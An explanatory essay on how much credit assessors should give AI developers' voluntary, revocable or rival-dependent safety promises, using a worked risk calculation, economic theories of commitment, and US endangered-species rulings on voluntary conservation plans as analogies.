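# How far voluntary, revocable or competitor-dependent safety commitments can offset an identified risk in AI development

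## What does it mean for a safety commitment to offset a risk?

A safety commitment offsets a risk to the extent that it justifies a lower estimate of that risk. The commitments considered here come from AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose models such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These models write text and code, answer technical questions and increasingly carry out long tasks without supervision. Since 2023 the leading developers have publicly promised to test models before release, to guard them against theft, to hold a model back if they cannot make it safe enough, and to let outsiders check some of this. Most of these commitments are voluntary, meaning that no law obliges the company to make them. Anyone judging how dangerous a developer's systems are must decide whether such a promise should lower the estimate, and by how much.

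### A weapon and a filter

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, published a primer on AI commitments, written by someone who had helped to develop the idea. It uses the example of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The concern is that the model could stand in for an expert adviser, so that far more people could produce and release such a weapon. In 2024 this was a hypothesis about future models, but by 2025 developers had begun to act on it. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

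An *identified risk* is a route to serious harm that an assessor has described and judged plausible for a particular model. Suppose the risk is that a model helps someone make a weapon, and the developer adds a filter, a second program that reads each request and blocks those that look like steps towards making one. Some of these requests will get past it. The *residual risk* is the risk that remains with the filter running, and the *credit* is the share of the original risk that the assessor subtracts because of the filter. If, hypothetically, ten in every thousand determined attempts would succeed without the filter and four would succeed with it, the residual risk is four in a thousand and the credit is 60 per cent.

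How much the filter offsets a risk depends on how well it works and against whom. Users find "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to cooperate with requests it should refuse. The Carnegie Endowment points out that anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may be able to remove its controls altogether. So the filter may greatly reduce the risk from people using the company's website but do nothing about a thief who runs a stolen copy on other machines.

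### Safeguards, plans and promises

Company announcements tend to list three things together: a filter that already runs on every request; a filter, audit or security upgrade planned for a later date; and a promise about future conduct, such as holding back the next model if tests show that it could guide a novice through making a weapon. Only the filter that already runs lowers the risk today.

The commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) mix measures that may already have been in place with promises about future systems. The companies agreed to limit access to unreleased model weights to staff whose jobs require it, which a company could already be doing. They agreed to develop watermarks for AI-generated images and sound, but set no deadline and included only systems introduced after the watermarking is developed. They also promised to have outside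 experts attack new models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), but only for models more powerful than any then on the market, so on the day of signing the promise covered no model that the public could use.

Promises about future conduct are usually *if-then commitments*: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model until they are. In the Carnegie Endowment's version for weapons advice, a developer whose model reaches the dangerous capability may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. Companies write such commitments into *safety frameworks*, published policies on which AI capabilities are dangerous and which safeguards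 they call for. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

A promise can change what a company does long before the condition that triggers it arises. In a statement quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, Anthropic reported that its security and red-teaming groups had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level of safeguards. An assessor can credit that effect once the new staff have built something that works. Plans with dates can also be checked. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), six companies agreed on 3 December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of that month and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. An assessor can check whether they meet those dates, but has no reason to lower the risk estimate until an auditor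 has examined the controls.

### Non-binding, revocable, competitor-dependent

A voluntary promise can still be binding, because "voluntary" describes how the promise came about, and a company can volunteer to sign a contract that then binds it. To judge what a promise is worth, an assessor needs to know whether anyone can enforce it, whether the company can change it, and whether it depends on rivals. A promise can be weak in one of these respects and strong in the others.

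A *non-binding* promise is one that nobody can legally enforce. The 2023 White House commitments contain no penalty for a company that breaks them, no clause about rivals, and no clause that lets a company rewrite what it promised. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

A *revocable* promise is one that the company can amend or withdraw on its own. A safety framework is the usual example, since the company that wrote it can publish a new version. A revocable promise may still bind while it lasts. If a developer contracted to give a government laboratory early access to its models but could end the arrangement on thirty days' notice, the laboratory could insist on access for those thirty days.

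The content or force of a *competitor-dependent* promise depends on what other developers do. For example, a developer might pledge to keep its weapons filter only while its main rivals keep theirs. Even if that pledge were an enforceable contract with no right to withdraw, the developer would no longer have to keep its filter once a main rival switched its own off.

A commitment can also depend on competitors through the way a company measures risk. *Absolute risk* is the whole risk that a developer's systems pose, whatever anyone else does. *Marginal risk* is what the developer adds to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. If a rival already offers an equally capable model with no filter, a company adds little marginal risk by removing its own filter, because the attackers it would have turned away can use the rival's model. But the absolute risk of the company's model rises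 as much as it would if the rival did not exist. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies describe the risk they are willing to accept in marginal terms. A promise to keep marginal risk under a fixed limit allows more absolute risk whenever a rival releases a more dangerous system, even if the wording of the promise stays the same.

### The joint pledges, 2023 to 2026

Developers have made many of their promises together, usually at a government's invitation. The series began on 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took on the eight commitments in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September. In its announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence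 Companies* (2023), the White House described the pledges as a "bridge to government action". Companies have since kept them unevenly, according to a study that Bengio and colleagues cite. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, four developers also agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release.

The most detailed joint text, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), came out of the next summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the two host governments announced that sixteen companies had accepted it. These included most of the large American developers, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the commitments.

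Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company assesses the risks of its most capable models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explains how its safeguards will keep risk below them, and decides in advance what to do if a model reaches one. Companies may then continue developing and deploying the model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". They commit not to develop or deploy it at all if no mitigation can keep the risk below the thresholds. Each company also undertook to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in France.

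The promise not to deploy is the strongest commitment in any of the joint pledges, and the text does not make it conditional on what rivals do. But each company judges whether the promise's own condition has been met. The company chooses the risk threshold, with input from its home government "as appropriate", then estimates the risk and decides whether what remains is low enough. It must explain how outsiders take part in that assessment, "if at all", and it may withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. The promise is in the fourth of eight numbered paragraphs detailing the companies' approaches, which the preamble says "may evolve in the future", provided that the companies publish their reasons.

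Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcoming the pledge at the time and adding that regulation would have to accompany it. The article also cites a Politico report that three of the four developers from Bletchley had not yet given the testing access they had agreed to.

Seventeen Chinese companies made their own pledges through an industry alliance in December 2024. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. In November seven companies backed a call from the French president, Emmanuel Macron, which covers warnings about known risks and mechanisms for shutting models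 down. The French announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). By early December several developers had also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which LaCasse traces to a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Many of the same companies appear on several of these lists, so an assessor who gave fresh credit for each signature could easily count one undertaking, such as outside testing, several times.

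### Who gives the credit

The company developing a model is the first to assess it. It must estimate the residual risk to decide whether to continue training and whether to release the model. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating such decisions before release.

*External reviewers* are bodies outside the company that examine its claims about risk, often with access to non-public material. They include government institutes, such as Britain's, and non-profits such as METR, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. A reviewer can spend a week trying to get past the weapons filter and report how often it failed. The reviewer judges whether the company's claim holds up, but the company usually still decides whether to release the model.

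*Organisations that grade companies* compare developers, largely from published documents. They decide whether a written promise should earn points before the company has had to keep it. *Regulators* decide whether a company has met its legal duties and whether a voluntary measure can count towards them. In the European Union, for example, developers may sign a voluntary code of practice that helps them comply with the binding AI Act.

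Any of the four can give a commitment too much credit, and the harm then comes from weakening other controls. Safety engineers prefer several independent layers of protection, so that one can fail without disaster. For example, a developer might vet every customer who wants to use its model for biology and promise a stronger filter for the spring. If an assessor counts the stronger filter now, the vetting could look redundant, and the developer could drop it to win business. If the filter then comes late or not at all, the public is in more danger than if the developer had promised nothing.

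Giving safety commitments too little credit is also harmful. A developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less careful competitors, as Bengio and colleagues observe. If assessors treat a company that has published thresholds and deadlines exactly like one that has published none, the first company gains nothing from publishing them and can later be accused of breaking them. It then has good reason to promise less next time, or to promise more vaguely, and outsiders lose the dates and thresholds they could have checked it against.

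An assessor could give a company credit for a safety commitment only once the promised measure works. That seems right for a filter or an audit, since the company still gets the credit, only later. It works badly for a promise to withhold a dangerous model. Before such a model exists, the assessor can inspect the company's preparations but can't observe whether it will withhold the model. By the time the assessor can observe this, they need to have already decided how far to rely on the promise.

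## How much risk reduction should a promise be credited with?

A promise to apply a safeguard lowers risk only if the company keeps the promise and the safeguard works. An assessor therefore has to estimate how likely the company is to be using the safeguard when the danger arises, and how much of the risk it would then remove. Multiplying an average for each gives the promise too much credit if companies tend to break it in the same conditions that make their models most dangerous.

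### The calculation

To avoid that mistake, the assessor takes each situation separately. For every situation, let *p* be its probability, *r* the risk in it without the safeguard, *e* the share of that risk that the safeguard removes when the company applies it, and *k* the chance that the promise is in force and the company carries it out. Then:

- risk without the promise = the sum of *p* × *r* over all situations
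- residual risk = the sum of *p* × *r* × (1 − *e* × *k*)
- credit = the sum of *p* × *r* × *e* × *k*, divided by the sum of *p* × *r*

Suppose a developer promises to run a weapons filter on its next model, and the risk is that someone uses the model in an attack during the following year. All figures are illustrative. The year has a 70 per cent chance of being calm. The developer then has time to test, and the risk without the filter is 1 per cent. The developer has a 30 per cent chance of being in a close race. It then releases more capable models after less testing, and the risk without the filter is 10 per cent. The filter removes 75 per cent of the risk whenever the developer runs it. The developer has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its promise in a calm year and a 25 per cent chance in a race.

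| | Calm | Close race | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Risk without the filter | 1% | 10% | |
| Contribution to total risk (percentage points) | 0.70 | 3.00 | 3.70 |
| Chance that the company keeps the promise | 0.95 | 0.25 | |
| Risk removed (percentage points) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.06 |
| Residual risk (percentage points) | 0.20 | 2.44 | 2.64 |

The promise removes 1.06 of the 3.7 points, so the credit is about 29 per cent and the residual risk about 2.6 per cent. On average the company keeps its promise with probability 0.74, and multiplying that average by 0.75 gives a reduction of 55.5 per cent, almost twice the true figure. This overstates the reduction because 81 per cent of the risk lies in the race, where the promise holds only one time in four.

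The 0.25 combines the chance that the promise is still in force during a race with the chance that, if it is, the company carries it out. Each might be 50 per cent. Under the Seoul commitments, for instance, each company judges for itself whether a model has reached the threshold, so it could leave the promise in force without acting on it. The filter may also work less well if engineers rush to finish it. If it removed only 50 per cent of the risk in a race, the credit would drop to 24 per cent.

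It is reasonable to assume that companies keep fewer promises in a race. When one laboratory weakens its safety standards, the others have a market incentive to follow, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found several frameworks that make safeguards depend on what competitors do, so in some cases a company can drop a safeguard in a race without breaking its word.

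### How long the promise lasts

A revocable promise also has to be in force when the danger arrives. If there is a 20 per cent chance each year that the company withdraws it, the chance that it lasts three years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent. The same promise therefore deserves more credit for a model due next spring than for one three years away. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) does similar arithmetic for catastrophes. A hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, but the probability of a catastrophe is about 11 per cent because each month's hazard applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

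If the filter promise covered a model three years away, and withdrawal were equally likely in all conditions, the credit would fall from 29 per cent to about 15 per cent. But companies probably withdraw promises more often in a race. If so, applying the same 51 per cent chance of survival in both conditions would repeat the mistake of using an average, and the assessor should estimate the promise's chance of survival separately for calm and for a race.

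Nobody has measured a yearly withdrawal rate for AI safety commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest, tracking individual commitments through twelve revisions of companies' safety frameworks. Of the 536 commitments in the earlier versions, 230 (about 43 per cent) were weakened, removed or moved to other documents. Outright removal was much rarer, at 31 of 361 commitments (about 9 per cent) in the eight revisions for which the company published some account of its changes.

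These are rates per revision, and the time between revisions varies. The 43 per cent may also be too high for a typical revision, because Zhu left out five revisions for which Anthropic had published a marked-up text. Zhu checked one of these separately and found material changes to only five commitments. Language models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. An assessor could use the figures to reject a withdrawal rate of zero, but could hardly use them to choose between 10 and 20 per cent a year.

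### Why companies break promises under pressure

A company can make a promise sincerely and later have good reason to break it. Kydland and Prescott (1977) described the same problem in government policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They call a policy *consistent* if, at every date, it is the best choice given what has already happened and given that later choices will follow the same principle. The best overall plan often fails this test, a problem known as *time inconsistency*. The background paper for their 2004 Nobel Prize in economics treats this problem as the article's key insight.

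Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to build. A government could announce that it will never pay for dams there. But once people have built houses, protecting them becomes the better choice, and people who foresee this build anyway. They point out that this can happen even if the government weighs the whole future correctly at each date, because by the time it decides about the dams, the announcement can no longer influence where people build.

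An AI developer is not a government, so this is only an analogy, but it fits a promise to delay a dangerous model. The promise is useful to the company when it makes it, because it may attract careful staff, reassure customers and make regulation seem less urgent. By the time the model is ready and a rival is about to release its own, the company has already had many of these benefits, and keeping its word may mean losing the market. An assessor who can foresee this should account for it when the company makes the promise.

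In the flood plain example, the remedy is a law against building. Patents are similar. Once an invention exists, society would gain if everybody could copy it, but few people would let governments wait until then to decide whether to protect it, because inventors would have less reason to invent.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) examined how people bind themselves when no such rule exists, and described the essence of commitment as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000. Saying so will not convince the seller. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more, any higher price will cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. The seller no longer has to trust the buyer's word, because the buyer has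 changed his own incentives.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Most safety promises are closer to what economists call *cheap talk* than to a bet. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines cheap talk as communication that is "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable". It can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability when her employer does not. If she would be unhappy in a job that does not suit her, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding, better-paid job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim that she is able. When a speaker has only a limited incentive to exaggerate, talk can convey some information, though less precisely.

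AI developers are probably in this last position. A careless company wants regulators to think it careful just as much as a careful one does. But a developer also has something to lose if its model causes a disaster, and its managers may not want to announce a plan they already know they will abandon. Farrell and Rabin reject the view that listeners should ignore all cheap talk. Their argument supports giving a bare promise some credit, but not much when the company would have made the same statement whatever it intended.

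A *costly signal* is an action whose cost makes a company less willing to take it if it doesn't intend to follow through. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts these costs by when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on what the sender does next. Sunk costs are immediate and can't be recovered. Instalment costs are future costs that the sender commits to now. Tying hands creates a cost only if the sender backs down. Reducible costs are immediate, but the sender recovers some of them by following through. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four mechanisms to AI. Its examples include large investments in test facilities (sunk costs), continuing verification of AI systems (instalment costs) and public commitments to test models (tying hands).

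In Quek's experiments, three of the four kinds of cost made a signal more credible only when the cost was high. The fourth kind, reducible costs, did so even when the cost was low. But the experiments measured whether people believed the sender, while an assessor needs to know whether the sender will follow through.

### What makes a promise harder to abandon

Money already spent is good evidence that a company meant its promise, but it is less certain that the company will keep it, since even an expensive test facility can be left idle. The spending helps most when it makes the promise cheaper to keep. A developer that has already built its weapons filter saves little by switching it off, unless the filter slows the service or annoys customers. A developer that has only budgeted for the filter can still save the whole cost by not building it. Quek observes that those who signal commitment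 through a series of payments may stop making them.

Penalties can deter a developer from breaking a promise, but they have to be large. Suppose a developer would gain $500 million by breaking its promise and releasing a model two months early, and a court has an even chance of enforcing the penalty. The penalty must then exceed $1 billion to outweigh the gain. Somebody must also be able to claim it. Schelling remarks that a corporation's "right" to be sued is really a power to make promises, because others will do business with a company they can take to court. A developer gives up that power if its safety framework disclaims any legal effect.

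A developer can take decisions away from the people under pressure by giving control to an outsider, such as an external reviewer with a contractual veto over releases. But the protection depends on who can lift the restriction. In Schelling's example, the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. A reviewer that depends on the developer for income could come under similar pressure to waive its veto.

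Public tests put the company's reputation at stake. According to Schelling, this works only if outsiders can see the promise and the outcome, and the promise leaves little room for discretion. A pledge to publish each month how many of 1,000 standard attacks got past the filter meets both conditions. Most of the pause commitments that Stelling and colleagues examined do not, because they contain phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Even a clear public pledge can fail. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, recalls that Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then dropped the pledge in 2025, citing competition as one reason.

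Schelling also recommends breaking a large promise into small ones. Two people who each agree to give a million dollars to charity if the other does may both be tempted to cheat. If they give in small instalments, neither risks more than one payment at a time. A developer could similarly build a record of keeping its promises by publishing a test at every release. That record would be useful, but keeping promises in calm conditions is weak evidence that the developer would keep them in a race. The method also depends on each side valuing future dealings more than the gain from cheating now, and a company that expects the winner of a race to take the whole market may value them less.

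All these features matter mainly because they affect whether the company keeps its promise in a race. In the worked example, raising the chance that it does so from 0.25 to 0.75 doubles the credit to 59 per cent and cuts the residual risk to 1.5 per cent. Raising the chance that it keeps the promise in calm conditions from 0.95 to 1 adds less than one percentage point to the credit.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

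No assessor could defend the figure of 0.25 against 0.1 or 0.5, but an assessor can report bounds. The risk is 3.7 per cent if the company never keeps its promise and a quarter of that, about 0.9 per cent, if it always does. These bounds assume that the estimates of the underlying risk and the filter's effectiveness are correct, and an assessor who doubts those estimates should widen the range. They also assume that the company does not drop another safeguard because of the promise. Doing so could push the risk above 3.7 per cent.

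The range from 0.9 to 3.7 per cent is wide, but some evidence would narrow it much more than other evidence. An assessor who knew only that the company keeps its promise 95 per cent of the time in calm conditions could place the residual risk between about 1.0 and 3.2 per cent. One who knew only that it keeps its promise 25 per cent of the time in a race could place the risk between 2.6 and 3.1 per cent. A year spent studying how a company behaves under pressure is therefore much more useful than one spent confirming that it behaves well when nothing is at stake.

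An assessor can also work backwards from the decision, by setting the limits first and then calculating what must be true to meet them. Gan does this for the productivity of safety research. In his scenario, a regulator wants to cap both the monthly hazard of catastrophe and the delay to AI development. It can keep to both caps only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, so it can't guarantee both if the evidence can't rule out a lower figure. For the filter, if the assessor will accept a risk of at most 2 per cent, the probability that the company keeps its promise in a race must be at least 53 per cent. Judging whether the evidence shows that the company would keep its promise more often than not is easier than defending a single estimate.

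### Credit as an incentive

Another objection is that zero credit gives companies less reason to promise anything. Wildeford, who thinks voluntary commitments are a good start but not enough, describes benefits that might then be lost. Airlines voluntarily adopted safety practices that later became the basis of formal regulation, and voluntary practice can show lawmakers which rules are workable. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so once a promised practice becomes common, ignoring it can count against a company.

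These are good reasons to want companies to make promises, but they are not evidence that a particular promise lowers the risk this year. If an assessor reports a risk of 1.6 per cent to encourage a company when the evidence supports 2.6 per cent, a regulator relying on the lower figure may relax another control. There are other ways to reward a company for promising that don't change the risk estimate, such as public recognition or an advantage in government contracts.

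Poorly assigned credit can also discourage strong promises. If an assessor gives "we may consider a pause" as much credit as an enforceable duty to pause, companies will choose the weaker wording. If every promise gets zero credit, a company gains nothing in the assessment by accepting a penalty or an outside veto. The incentive argument best supports credit that rises with the strength of the promise. In the worked example, a developer that hands over enough control to triple its reliability in a race doubles its credit because the risk really is lower.

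A bare promise should therefore get a little credit, and more as the developer makes it harder to break. But the assessor should publish the no-credit figure beside the credited one, much as some regulators outside AI start from a baseline that excludes voluntary measures. The credited figure is suitable for comparing developers. The no-credit figure of 3.7 per cent is a better guide to whether another safeguard can safely be removed, because the promised reduction may never happen.

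## How do regulators outside AI treat voluntary safety measures?

American environmental regulators, like AI risk assessors, have long had to decide how far to rely on voluntary promises. An oil company may promise to keep its wells away from a rare lizard, or a factory may promise to run below capacity, and an agency must decide whether stricter rules are still necessary. The agencies that protect endangered species lost several court cases in the 1990s after relying on such promises, and in 2003 they set out what evidence they would require in future. For air pollution, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was stricter and counted only limits that the federal government could enforce, until a court told it in 1995 to justify this policy or end it.

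### The Oregon salmon ruling

Under the Endangered Species Act, a species is *endangered* if it is in danger of extinction in all or a significant part of its range, and *threatened* if it is likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future. The Fish and Wildlife Service decides the status of land species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service decides that of ocean species and salmon. Once an agency lists a species as endangered, harming or capturing it is illegal except in narrow circumstances, and federal agencies must ensure that their projects do not jeopardise its survival. States and industries therefore have good reason to offer voluntary protection if it might keep a species off the list.

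Oregon made such an offer for its coastal coho salmon. More than a million spawned each year in the early 1900s, but fewer than 40,000 did in 1991–92. After the Fisheries Service proposed in 1995 to list them as threatened, Oregon's governor launched a restoration plan. The state had already cut fishing sharply and was releasing far fewer hatchery fish, which can weaken wild populations. By 1996 the number of spawning fish had risen to about 78,000. But logging, farming and building had damaged the rivers, and many of the measures to repair them were voluntary or had not yet started. Fisheries Service staff gave the plan a low chance of reversing 11 of the 17 causes of habitat decline they examined, and a moderate chance of reversing the other six.

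In April 1997 the Fisheries Service signed an agreement under which Oregon would consider stronger forestry rules, and then decided not to list the salmon. Either side could end the agreement on 30 days' notice. The agency reasoned that the salmon were unlikely to become endangered before Oregon improved its habitat measures, and promised to reconsider if the state had not done so within two years.

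Environmental groups sued, and Magistrate Judge Janice Stewart of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon set the decision aside in *Oregon Natural Resources Council v. Daley* (1998). She held that the agency had looked only two years ahead, although the Act required it to consider the foreseeable future. She also held that it could not count measures Oregon had not yet taken, because the Act refers to efforts "being made".

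Voluntary measures were a harder question because the Act is ambiguous about them. It requires agencies to consider whether "existing regulatory mechanisms" are adequate, which seems to exclude anything voluntary. But it also requires them to take account of states' "efforts" to protect a species, a word broad enough to include voluntary programmes. Stewart concluded that without some way of enforcing compliance, voluntary action was as speculative as future action, and that an agency should give both "no weight". For example, the Fisheries Service had no reason to end the agreement, but the 30-day clause allowed a new governor who disliked the plan to do so at any time.

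Stewart did credit a federal forest plan already in force, although the Endangered Species Act had not required it. The evidence suggested that the plan protected salmon well on federal land. But federal land made up only 35 per cent of the area, so the plan could not justify leaving the salmon off the Act's list. An AI assessor can likewise credit a working weapons filter only for attacks made through the company's own service.

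Her argument about the purpose of listing applies even more directly to AI. The government lists species to force the changes that will save them. A species that will decline unless a state changes its laws is already threatened, and the hope that the state will change them is not a reason to leave the species unprotected. Similarly, an AI developer might ask a regulator not to require a filter because it already plans to add one. The requirement burdens the developer little if that plan is firm, and is necessary if it isn't.

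The Fisheries Service listed the salmon as threatened that August to comply with the ruling, according to the Columbia Basin Bulletin's *NMFS LISTS OREGON COHO AS THREATENED*. Oregon and the federal government appealed but later dropped the appeal, as the plaintiffs' lawyers reported in Earthjustice's *Oregon and Federal Government Drop Appeal to Block Coho Salmon Listing*. The appeals court therefore never ruled on Stewart's "no weight" rule in this case.

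### The 2003 tests for conservation promises

Stewart also criticised the Fisheries Service for inconsistency. It had faulted a similar programme in California because landowners' participation was voluntary, yet had accepted Oregon's largely voluntary habitat measures without explaining the difference. Written criteria make such inconsistency harder. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service adopted some in their *Policy for Evaluation of Conservation Efforts When Making Listing Decisions* (2003).

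The agencies agreed with their critics that they could not rely on "speculative promises of future action", but they did not adopt Stewart's rule. They argued that deciding whether a species is at risk means predicting its future, and that it would be odd to predict future harm while ignoring future protection. They would count voluntary and future measures if the agencies were certain enough that the parties would carry them out and that the measures would work.

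The policy covers measures in a written agreement or plan that the parties have not yet carried out or have not yet shown to be effective. To judge the *certainty of implementation*, the agencies consider nine factors:

- who will carry out the measure, and with what staff, money and other resources
- the parties' legal authority and their commitment to proceed
- any legal procedures they must complete first, such as an environmental review
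- the permits and permissions they need, with a high level of certainty that they will get them
- how much voluntary participation the measure needs, with a high level of certainty that they will obtain it
- any laws or regulations the measure needs, which must already be in place
- a high level of certainty that the parties will obtain the funding
- a schedule with dates for each stage
- approval of the agreement by all the parties

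To judge the *certainty of effectiveness*, they consider six more:

- the threats that the measure addresses, and how it reduces them
- explicit intermediate objectives, with dates
- the necessary steps, in detail
- measurable and scientifically valid signs of success
- arrangements for monitoring and reporting progress
- "adaptive management", which means changing the measure as evidence comes in

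Some commenters on the draft wanted a lower standard, under which a plan's sponsors would only have to explain how they would attract enough landowners or raise enough money. The agencies refused because an explanation would not make them certain that the landowners or the money would appear. By the agencies' standard, an AI developer that promised an outside audit would get no credit for describing how it would look for an auditor. It would need something closer to a signed contract, a budget and a date.

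Other commenters wanted the agencies to recognise parties that had kept earlier promises. The agencies agreed that a good record makes a party more credible, but declined to make it a separate factor because requiring a record would shut out newcomers, who might provide certainty in other ways. They also warned that a project's momentum can fade and is not enough on its own.

One commenter proposed that the agencies consider their power to list a species later if a plan failed. The agencies replied that they "do not make any listing determinations based on our ability to change our decisions". The commenter's mistake is also possible with AI. A regulator's power to intervene next year may be a good reason to keep watching a developer, but it does not show that the developer's models are safe today.

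Under the policy, a measure counts against listing only if the agencies are certain enough about it, in which case they can treat the threat as already reduced. A promise that is merely quite likely to succeed gets no credit. The filter promise in the worked example, which the company would keep only one time in four during a race, would therefore probably get no credit instead of 29 per cent. This protects the public from weak promises, but it makes a mistaken acceptance more harmful, because the agency then relies on a promise as though the parties had already kept it. The factors also include no figure for a "high level of certainty", so two officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same plan.

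The agencies therefore continue to monitor any measure that helped keep a species off the list. They reconsider the decision if the parties fall behind schedule, miss their objectives or fail to respond to a worsening threat, or if new information suggests that the species' status has changed.

All this evidence takes a lot of work to produce. The agencies estimated that an agreement would take 2,500 hours of work on average, plus 320 hours for monitoring and 80 for reporting. One commenter objected that demanding so much in advance would undermine the voluntary nature of agreements. The agencies instead expected more people to volunteer if they knew their efforts were likely to count.

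### The dunes sagebrush lizard

In December 2010 the US Fish and Wildlife Service proposed to list the dunes sagebrush lizard as endangered. The lizard lives only among the shinnery oak dunes of south-eastern New Mexico and western Texas, in one of the country's main oil regions. Landowners and companies in New Mexico could already join voluntary agreements to protect it, but Texas had no similar agreements, and the Service thought that oil and gas operators would need to enrol throughout the lizard's range.

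Texas then developed a plan with the Service. Members would avoid the lizard's habitat where possible and compensate for unavoidable damage. The plan capped total habitat loss at 1 per cent for the first three years and at 10 per cent over thirty years. In return, the Service assured members that they would face no additional restrictions if it later listed the lizard. This gave companies a reason to join early, whether or not they expected the plan to prevent a listing.

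In June 2012 the Service withdrew its proposal. Members had by then enrolled 71 per cent of the lizard's habitat in Texas and paid more than $773,000 in fees. In New Mexico, 95 per cent of the habitat was under a voluntary agreement, closed to oil and gas leasing or covered by a federal land plan. Surveys had also found more places where the lizard lived. But the voluntary agreements were critical to the decision. Without them, the Service would have expected the threat from oil and gas to continue.

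Two environmental groups challenged the decision. In the D.C. Circuit's *Defenders of Wildlife v. Jewell* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld it and rejected several objections to the Texas plan:

- **Incentives.** The groups argued that companies would stop joining once the proposed listing had gone, and that members might leave, since they would lose little more than their fees and credits. The court accepted the Service's answer that it could still list the lizard if enrolment fell, which gave companies a reason to stay.
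- **Selective enrolment.** Members had enrolled only a little over half of some of the most important habitat, and a larger share of the land where lizards were least likely to live. The groups suspected companies of gaming the system, but the court did not think the pattern clearly showed bad faith.
- **The schedule.** The plan had no implementation schedule, which is one of the nine factors. The court accepted the caps on habitat loss and a review after three years as a reasonable substitute.
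- **Secrecy.** The groups warned that state confidentiality laws would prevent the Service from learning which properties were in the plan and what their owners had agreed to do. The court still found the Service's confidence in the plan reasonable.

The ruling gives only limited support to voluntary agreements. The judges decided only whether the Service had reasonable grounds for thinking the plan would work, and they described their own review as "highly deferential". They did not decide whether the Act allows an agency to rely on unenforceable agreements at all, because the groups had given up that argument in the lower court. They therefore neither confirmed nor rejected Stewart's view that such agreements deserve no weight.

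Eight years later the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service changed its mind and listed the lizard as endangered. Its *Endangered Species Status for the Dunes Sagebrush Lizard* (2024) reported that the Texas plan "has not performed as expected". The Service blamed a significant fall in enrolment over several years, errors in carrying out the plan, the activities of companies outside it, and the way that enrolled and unenrolled properties were divided. It did not know where, or to what extent, members in Texas had carried out the promised measures. A second Texas agreement, signed in 2020, had similar problems.

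The environmental groups had predicted much of this, including the fall in enrolment and the lack of information, but that does not prove they were right about the cause. Companies may have left because they no longer feared a listing, but the Service did not say why enrolment fell. The Service also listed the lizard for reasons that had little to do with broken promises. Better maps showed more clearly how much habitat was gone, and the lizard faced threats from climate change and from mining for the sand used in fracking.

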